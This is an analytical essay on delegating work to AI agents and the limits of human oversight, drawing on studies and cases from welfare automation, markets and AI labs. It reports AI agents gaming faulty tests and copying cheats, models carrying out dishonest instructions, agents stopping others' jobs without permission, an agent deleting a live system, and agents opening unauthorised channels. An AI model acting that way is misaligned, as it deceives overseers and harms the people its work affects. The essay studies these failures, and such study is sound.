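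The AI in this model usually shares the principal's aims, so the theory is of little use for understanding misalignment. It does suggest that people will become less attentive as agents improve, even if nobody is lazy. Human reviewers may therefore be least attentive when the agent makes few mistakes, even if some of those mistakes are serious.

### How much one company delegates

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much work it delegates to its AI model, Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that figure in June 2026. In October, Infobae reported from the company's securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from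 less than 1% in February. This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so AI helped to measure how much work had been delegated to it.

An AI agent can write most of the code while people still decide what to build. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that across about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, people typically made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. That division is probably reassuring for a well-specified piece of software. It is less reassuring in the benefits office, where the manager planned to clear the backlog and asking applicants for one more document counted as a decision about how to do it.

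Planning may be shifting too. In an internal experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research. The Next Web reports that Claude's choice was at least as good as the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the company did not think AI had doubled the pace of its research by August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

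Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of the roughly 250,000 conversations researchers examined.

In a report covered by The Decoder, the company itself warned that if AI systems came to build their successors without people, occasional misalignment could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lost control of the systems. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E* would approach zero for decisions about how the next AI agent is built.

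### Asking for dishonesty without saying so

Principal-agent theory is mostly about delegates who fail their principals. A delegate that obeys too readily can also be a problem, because some principals want things they would be ashamed to ask for.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game psychologists often use to measure cheating. Each participant watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported, so reporting sixes earned the most. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways.

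| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll in person | 95% |
| A program, by rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program, by training data | Picked one of three sets of examples, from fully honest to all sixes | About 50% |
| A program, by goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

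In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit without telling the machine, or themselves, exactly how to do it.

The last row probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been classed as honest about 14% of the time. Still, the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and many participants chose the most profitable setting.

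People usually instruct AI agents by goal. A manager who tells a benefits agent to clear the backlog while keeping wrongful payments low is setting goals much more than specifying rules for how to reach them. This can cause trouble even when the manager is honest, and a dishonest manager would find it convenient.

To compare human and machine delegates, the researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language. They found no evidence in the die game that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. But according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, GPT-4, a language model, carried out 93% of requests for full cheating, while human delegates carried out 42%, even though they earned a bonus for complying. In a second game, where cheating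 meant hiding income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 61% for GPT-4 and 26% for people.

Those results show that the models of 2023 and 2024 could refuse dishonest instructions but mostly didn't. The most effective remedy was a sentence at the end of the user's message that specifically prohibited misreporting the die. General reminders about fairness did much less. An office cannot write a separate prohibition for every dishonest thing a manager might want, and a manager who wants something dishonest will not add the prohibition. Later models may refuse more often, but an office would have to test that before relying on it.

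People used delegates to distance themselves from wrongdoing long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who could choose a human delegate to share out money tended to choose the one who would give away the least. The paper itself found that delegating to machines can make people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, so such delegation does not always make people behave worse. Köbis and colleagues add that an institution may lose an unnoticed safeguard, the half or more of its staff who would have declined to carry out dishonest instructions.

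### When nobody on the team is responsible

So far the delegate has been a single agent, but companies increasingly use teams of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) describes experiments that gave the same job to one agent and to a team of nine. The team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

One job for the agents was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases while keeping the average cost under $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed the program to treat at most 14, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

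Programs produced by teams of AI agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than those produced by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, and about one for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. An institution therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

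Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychological research on bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Each coder worked on its own module. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. Across the models, a single agent's program scored 24 points higher on average than a team's. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, so they explain about 84% of it.

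That figure calls for some caution. Another Claude model recorded the behaviours from the transcripts. It had information about how each run ended, which might have influenced what it recorded, although it had to quote evidence for every entry. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The researchers treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, although the team of agents was also following an instruction when it saved money.

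The remedies resemble those that human committees use. Having the coders review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible. The best results came from making one coder the safety lead, with the power to change anyone's file, and having the manager write down what a safe system required.

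### When everyone has their own agent

A team of agents with one employer can at least appoint a lead. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people who have to share something. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The paper compares one agent serving everyone, called a coordinator, with teams in which each person has a separate agent.

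Teams usually did worse than the coordinator, even when their agents could talk to each other. On the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams also had more idle agents. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents were less passive and often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission.

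In the clinic, sharing information wasn't always enough. Urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, which meant moving someone else's. In scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. For 80% of the patients the teams failed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end, but the patient still had no timely appointment.

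Some of these failures were easy to fix. Every clinic agent was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on what it heard from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. These three instructions raised Opus 5's success across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A hospital manager could not change the habits of fifty receptionists overnight with three instructions. For group orders, appointing a lead to handle checkout made little difference, but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped a lot.

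The coordinator's success does not quite justify putting one agent in charge of everything. It could see everyone's requests, which few human managers ever can, and people may have good reasons to want their own representative. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that when agents meet in a shared workspace, there may be nobody who can appoint a lead or write the instructions.

### How cheating spreads

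In both of these studies, agents mostly failed by neglecting things. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents also learn misconduct from each other. It reports 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance, involving 20,111 agents, with an agent counted again for each round it played. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The rules prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

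When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, though the pattern held for every other OpenAI model Vaid tried. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

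An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, since changing only the label from "rejected" to "accepted" made them much more likely to copy. Agents can also see in the record a method that works on a problem where honest code always fails, which would explain why some copied even a rejected cheat. Deleting rejected work from the record might therefore help, but Vaid didn't test that.

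Vaid also put one persistent cheat into networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. In the networks, cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating was more persistent when an agent stayed in the same conversation. Of these agents, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen the accepted cheat.

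### Are these just the failures of human organisations?

Teams of AI agents seem to repeat the failures of human groups, in which bystanders wait for someone else to act, people with a common budget overspend it, and staff cut corners once they see a colleague get away with it. The researchers borrow explanations from social psychology, and several of the remedies come from ordinary management. These parallels favour the view that AI only speeds up what institutions already do.

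But none of the three studies gave the same tasks to teams of people, so they cannot show whether agents work together better or worse than humans do. They compare an agent working alone with the same model working in a group. This comparison may be more useful to an institution, because it shows what tests of a single agent will miss.

Vaid's results also complicate the idea that copies of an agent will all object to an order or all comply. Cheating among copies of one model rose from 7% to 94% depending on what they had seen. Copies share the same susceptibility, which could be worse than sharing the same behaviour, because testing one copy in conditions where it behaves well would not reveal the susceptibility or the cheating it can lead to. People in an office are susceptible to different things, and there is often someone who won't copy the others.

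### An authorised agent with the wrong target

An agent can also harm its institution without any bad influence from colleagues, by pursuing the measure its manager gave it. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, call this "institutional compromise" and distinguish it from an agent escaping and gathering resources. Here the agent has authorised access but optimises beyond what its operators intended. They consider this the more immediate danger because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have.

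In their example, from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix. It decided the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. The case shows that an authorised agent can do serious damage, but it is an imperfect example of pursuing a metric, because the outage was easy to notice and engineers ended it within a day.

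The benefits agent would be harder to catch. In each letter, it asks for a document that the rules allow the office to request, and each closed file looks as if the applicant lost interest. A supervisor who reads the file will find nothing wrong. In the earlier illustration, the delegate had real authority over 81% of decisions at 300 a day. If reading a file reveals the problem with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, that share rises to 93% with the same number of decisions. The agent would gain nearly as much real authority by making the reviews uninformative as by deciding 5,000 claims a day.

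Whether an AI agent does more harm this way than a clerk with a quota depends partly on how the institution responds to early success. Bollinger and colleagues conclude from interviews with 14 experts that as agents prove useful, operators check them less and gradually hand over authority "they never intended to give". In Aghion and Tirole's model, principals decide how closely to supervise by weighing the advantages and disadvantages. The manager of the benefits office may never make that decision, because the backlog is shrinking and nothing obvious prompts it.

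The experts suggested looking for an agent that does far more than its task requires, such as one that suddenly produces much more paperwork. Aghion and Tirole propose another measure that would suit an office like this one, which is how often the principal overrules the delegate. This count can mislead because, they warn, delegates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. With an AI agent, a falling count might mean that its decisions have improved or that the supervisor has stopped checking them.

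## Can speed alone turn a familiar risk into a new one?

A supervisor who has stopped checking an agent will still hear about its mistakes eventually, through an appeal, an audit or a news report. The faster the agent works, the more harm it can do before then. People need time to notice that something is wrong, agree on what to do, and do it. If a system can do unacceptable harm in less time than that, they have lost control of it, even if it has no aims of its own and its off switch works. Wiener gave a version of this warning in 1960.

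### A model with three numbers

The argument fits in one line:

harm before stopping = harmful actions per day × harm of each × days until someone notices and stops them

Suppose a clerk who handles simple renewals makes 10 decisions an hour for 8 hours a day, and an AI agent makes 1,000 an hour around the clock. Both make a harmful mistake in 0.1% of cases, and nobody finds out for 60 days. The clerk makes 4,800 decisions in that time, about 5 of them harmful. The agent makes 1,440,000, of which 1,440 are harmful. To keep the agent's harmful decisions as few as the clerk's, the office would have to catch the problem within five hours.

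This comparison is a little unfair because the agent does the work of 300 clerks. At the same error rate, 300 clerks would also make 1,440 harmful decisions, so speed has not made the average household worse off. But the clerks would make many different mistakes, which their colleagues might spot, while an agent is more likely to repeat the same one.

The office may also notice the problem sooner as errors multiply, because more errors bring more complaints. Suppose it opens an inquiry after the fifth harmful decision, and the inquiry takes ten days while the work continues. The clerk will probably make one more harmful decision in that time, while the agent, which makes its fifth within about five hours, will make another 240. Nearly all the extra harm comes after the office knows about the problem, so pausing the agent when the inquiry opens would help far more than finding the first error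 sooner.

Extra staff can shorten those ten days only so far, because twenty supervisors can't understand a fault twenty times faster than one. When serious harm happens faster than one competent person can react, adding supervisors doesn't help, and by the earlier test the risk has become different in kind. An automatic brake might still work, and financial markets relied on such brakes before AI agents existed.

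### Two market failures from before AI agents

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), described how one firm used a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion in a nervous market that was short of buyers. The contracts were futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

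The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. Its designers probably took high volume to mean there were plenty of buyers. But when high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed the same contracts among themselves, volume rose without any new demand. The program then sold faster, which pushed prices down further. At 20,000 contracts a minute, it would aim to sell 1,800. According to the regulators' final report, the sale began at 2:32 p.m., and in one 14-second stretch high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

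Chilton said that the disruption spread to other markets within minutes. For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities ran 5 to 20 seconds late or more, according to ForexLive (2010), so anyone trying to follow the disruption was looking at old information. At 2:45:28, the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The trading under investigation had lasted less than an hour, but the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took almost five months to explain it, releasing their full findings on 30 September, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

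The trading firm Knight Capital had no such pause on 1 August 2012. A coding defect stopped its order router from detecting when an order had been filled, so the router kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes after the market opened, it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 for customers, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million, the SEC found. That averages about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, though Knight took part of the loss later, when it sold the shares it had bought by mistake.

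Slow human reactions explain only part of this. Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the router. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Knight also had a tool that monitored its financial risk, but according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, it hadn't linked the tool to its order-entry system. The tool therefore couldn't stop orders when losses passed a limit, and orders kept going out while engineers looked for the cause.

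Both cases support the continuity view. The programs were simple, followed fixed rules and did enormous damage faster than people could respond. Preventing a repeat did not require a theory of machine goals. Knight needed to link two pieces of software it already owned and have someone read incoming messages.

### When a circuit breaker works

A market circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move too far. Under current American rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends the day's trading. In May 2010 the first threshold was 10%, and the market stopped falling just short of it. Regulators then added limits for individual shares and lowered the market-wide thresholds. The revised market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, early in the pandemic.

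In the model's terms, a circuit breaker cuts the time it takes to stop harmful actions to almost nothing, without changing the rate at which they occur. Markets are unusually well suited to this. An exchange records every trade and publishes a price every second, so a computer can detect when something is wrong. The exchange can also halt all trading at once, and most investors lose little by waiting 15 minutes.

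The benefits office has no equivalent of a share price. It could halt the agent whenever refusals doubled, but that breaker would catch only a sudden fault, not an agent that closed a few extra files each day. Even a well-chosen breaker can't recall letters that have already gone out, and when agents work across several organisations' computers, no single organisation may be able to stop them all. A fast shutdown is also of little use if nobody knows it is needed. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents first opened unauthorised channels in May 2026, but the company detected the activity only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

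Stopping can also do harm. If the benefits agent is the only system sending out rent support, halting it on a Friday means some tenants miss their rent on Monday. In January 2016 China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Investors who feared being locked in hurried to sell as prices neared the limit. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator dropped the scheme.

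Engineers can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what should happen when a system is stopped. While the agent is off, the office might use a simple program that keeps paying existing claims and holds back every new refusal. This requires keeping the old software and some people who understand it.

### Armies have no exchange to halt them

Two armies at war have no authority above them that can pause both. If only one side waits for a person to approve each shot, that side may lose. Each therefore has a reason to automate, even if both would be safer going slowly.

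Sometimes an attack comes too fast for people to decide how to respond, so the defence has to be automatic. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears over the horizon 27 kilometres away reaches a ship in 90 seconds. At three times that speed it takes 30 seconds, and a crew that needs a minute to decide will be too late. Navies have had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically for decades. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons exempts some supervised defences of this kind from the senior review it requires for many other autonomous weapons. Fast defences have also hit friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen.

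The deadline is much less obvious when officers choose targets to bomb. In April 2024, the magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten. At that pace, one officer could approve about 180 targets an hour, including about 18 mistakes. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets independently.

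If the officers' account is right, those 20 seconds were the result of commanders wanting more targets than their staff could examine, not of an incoming missile. Software made it possible to produce that many targets. This kind of institutional pressure is familiar, but the tool used to meet it was much faster.

Rivals can agree to go slowly when the stakes frighten both of them. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement gave neither country a way to check the other's systems, so it works only as long as each believes the other or would want a person in charge anyway.

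### Is AI research itself speeding up?

In all these cases the system was fast but stayed the same while people tried to understand it. AI research could produce a different problem if each new model helps build the next, because the system could then change before anyone has finished evaluating it. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues found that observers disagree about whether this is happening. Some expect rapid acceleration that leaves people less able to understand and control AI. Others see AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software.

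The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work at the company. The roughly doubled pace METR reported applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), benchmark scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as in that period, and METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4.

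METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. It found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster.

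Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the pace of the researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, treats progress as coming from two sources, better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, making two. If computing power still contributes one, methods must contribute three to bring the total to four. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If these matter equally and the computers don't change, then

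speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

so tripling the pace of methods takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, and raises it to perhaps ten because the easiest improvements go first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve.

The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the square root comes from a deliberately simple model and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the true gain. Cotra's reasoning still explains how engineers could feel that AI had transformed their work while the company's models improved only twice as fast.

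Google reached a different conclusion about itself. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, and said that people remained involved even as AI automated some components. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming that the process runs by itself.

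The report and the interview can both be right. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project then takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. If coding takes 10% of the time, the project goes about 1.1 times as fast, which might not show up in a yearly trend. AI can therefore matter a great deal to the people using it before it changes the overall pace. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after several more releases, and a company can release models more often without making each one much better.

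Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This method improves capabilities regardless of who invented it. Overall, the evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated, though by an uncertain amount. The evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace is weaker.

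It is harder to say how long the speed-up will last. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes that possibility seriously but thinks many forecasters have shifted their views too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, advises readers to prepare for both a wild 2027 and a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

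Even a doubling of the pace of progress makes oversight harder. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. At twice the old pace, sixteen weeks bring as much progress as thirty-two used to, so the models the public was reading about were already well behind the ones in use. Anthropic's models are also close to the top scores on many of the company's benchmarks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

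### Who sets the pace?

People who consider AI a normal technology can reply that institutions choose how fast it acts. Someone at Knight decided to let the router trade without a limit, and commanders decide how many targets an officer must review. Google's engineers still guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Kavukcuoglu says the company will keep human oversight. If institutions adopt AI slowly and give it power in stages, they also decide how quickly it can do harm.

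This reply is strongest for an organisation without rivals. A ministry could let its agent draft decisions in seconds and still hold every refusal for two days before it takes effect. At the error rate in the model, about 48 harmful decisions would be waiting at any time, and staff could cancel all of them. The agent would work just as fast, but most of its mistakes would not yet have hurt anyone.

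A company with competitors may not feel free to wait two days. Torreggiani and colleagues compare the present rush with the steam age, when industrialists argued that innovation moved too fast for rules, and deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. The owners who moved first took the profits, while other people bore much of the harm. Governments eventually dealt with this familiar risk through inspection and common standards, but they had decades to do so, and boilers did not become more capable while they were being inspected.

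The two-day hold also has a weakness unrelated to competition. An agent that makes 24,000 decisions a day and refuses one in ten would have 4,800 refusals waiting in the queue at any time. If nobody can read that many carefully, the harmful ones will still take effect, just two days later.

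## Can people still check the decisions that machines make?

Holding refusals for two days protects households only if somebody can pick out the wrong ones in time. With 2,400 new refusals a day and six minutes for each, that takes 240 hours of reading a day, or 32 people doing nothing else. A ministry could hire them, but they might still catch very little. To check a decision properly, a reviewer needs five things:

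- Information: the facts behind the decision, such as the tenant's own letter as well as the agent's summary of it.
- Competence: enough knowledge of housing law, and of the agent's habits, to recognise a mistake.
- Time: long enough to read the file before the decision takes effect.
- Authority: the power to change the decision or stop the system that keeps producing it.
- No penalty for saying no: a reviewer who misses a target with every objection will soon object less.

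Having four of these rarely makes up for lacking the fifth. An excellent lawyer with 20 seconds per file still has the formal right to decide, but in practice the AI agent decides. Governments made this mistake well before they had AI agents.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, an automated scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from Australian welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Catherine Holmes led a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, into the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

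For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income recipients declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. Staff reviewed the most suspicious mismatches, about 20,000 a year. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was supposed to deal with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Reviewing them at the old rate would have taken 43 years, so the department planned to reduce human involvement and preferably remove it.

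The system had no staff to find out what people had earned and when, so it used averages. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully declaring no income. If her employer gave only the yearly total, the system spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It then counted A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she had claimed benefits, and calculated that she owed money. The law based benefits on actual income in each fortnight, so averaging was wrong in principle as well as in her case.

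She could object if the letter reached her. Recipients had to explain earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department still expanded from a trial of around 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, contacting as many people each week as its staff used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging.

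Many people noticed the problem. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what anyone had earned. The department fixed those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunal did not publish. In 2018 a law firm's draft advice reached the same conclusion, and nobody asked for the final version. The tribunal members had the competence and the facts, but in practice they had authority only over individual cases.

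The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could look at the whole scheme. Officials first gave him only the legal advice that supported averaging. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, they provided it with a false explanation of why it no longer mattered. In April 2017 he reported that the system raised accurate debts, and from then on ministers cited his report in response to critics.

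The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, as it prepared to settle a court case it expected to lose. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from a later government, puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. Some young men took their own lives after the scheme sent them debts, and their mothers spoke to the royal commission, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia’s Robodebt scheme*.

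The continuity view explains nearly all of this. The program did little more than division, and the wish for savings, the haste and the dishonesty came from people. Staff had been able to pursue only 20,000 people a year, and automation removed that limit, which nobody had thought of as a safeguard.

### What a human signature can hide

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who said the key message was basically that "there should have been a human in the loop". Many governments now have policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms.

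People often can't check a machine's decisions, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it and to miss problems it doesn't flag. Green argues that training does not reliably cure this bias. Simple arithmetic helps explain why. If the benefits agent gets 97 cases in 100 right, a reviewer who approves everything unread is also right 97 times. Suppose a more careful reviewer catches two of the three mistakes but wrongly overturns 5% of the good decisions. She leaves about six errors per hundred cases, twice as many as the reviewer who reads nothing. Her manager might well conclude that checking makes things worse. He would be right on a simple count of errors, but a family can lose its home over a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful payment only costs the office money.

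Green also argues, more originally, that requiring a human reviewer can do harm by making a flawed system acceptable. A legislature would probably not let an AI agent with a known fault refuse housing support on its own, but it might agree if the contract promised that an officer would approve every refusal. If the officer has six seconds per case, the review makes families no safer, but it lets the ministry answer its critics and the vendor blame the officer.

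It is hard to know how often agencies keep systems they would have dropped without the promise of a reviewer. Robodebt is not a clear example, because its designers boasted of the savings from having fewer people involved. The Ombudsman's report fits very well, because a reviewer who lacked information approved the scheme and his approval kept it going.

Green would shift the burden of oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it, and the public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Robodebt also raises a problem for this proposal, because the Ombudsman was an institution and officials misled him. But Green's review would be public and come before launch. A published justification for Robodebt would have had to explain income averaging, and any welfare lawyer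 could have quickly spotted the problem.

Green has also pointed out that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Hindi (2025) reports in *Green*, a university news item. AI agents can make both problems worse.

### When writing outruns reading

Software companies are a good place to study whether people still check machines' decisions, because they record who approved what. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

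Output per active developer doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The company also had more people writing code, so total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
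| Changes that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

People were checking more changes than before, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that reviewers commented on rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

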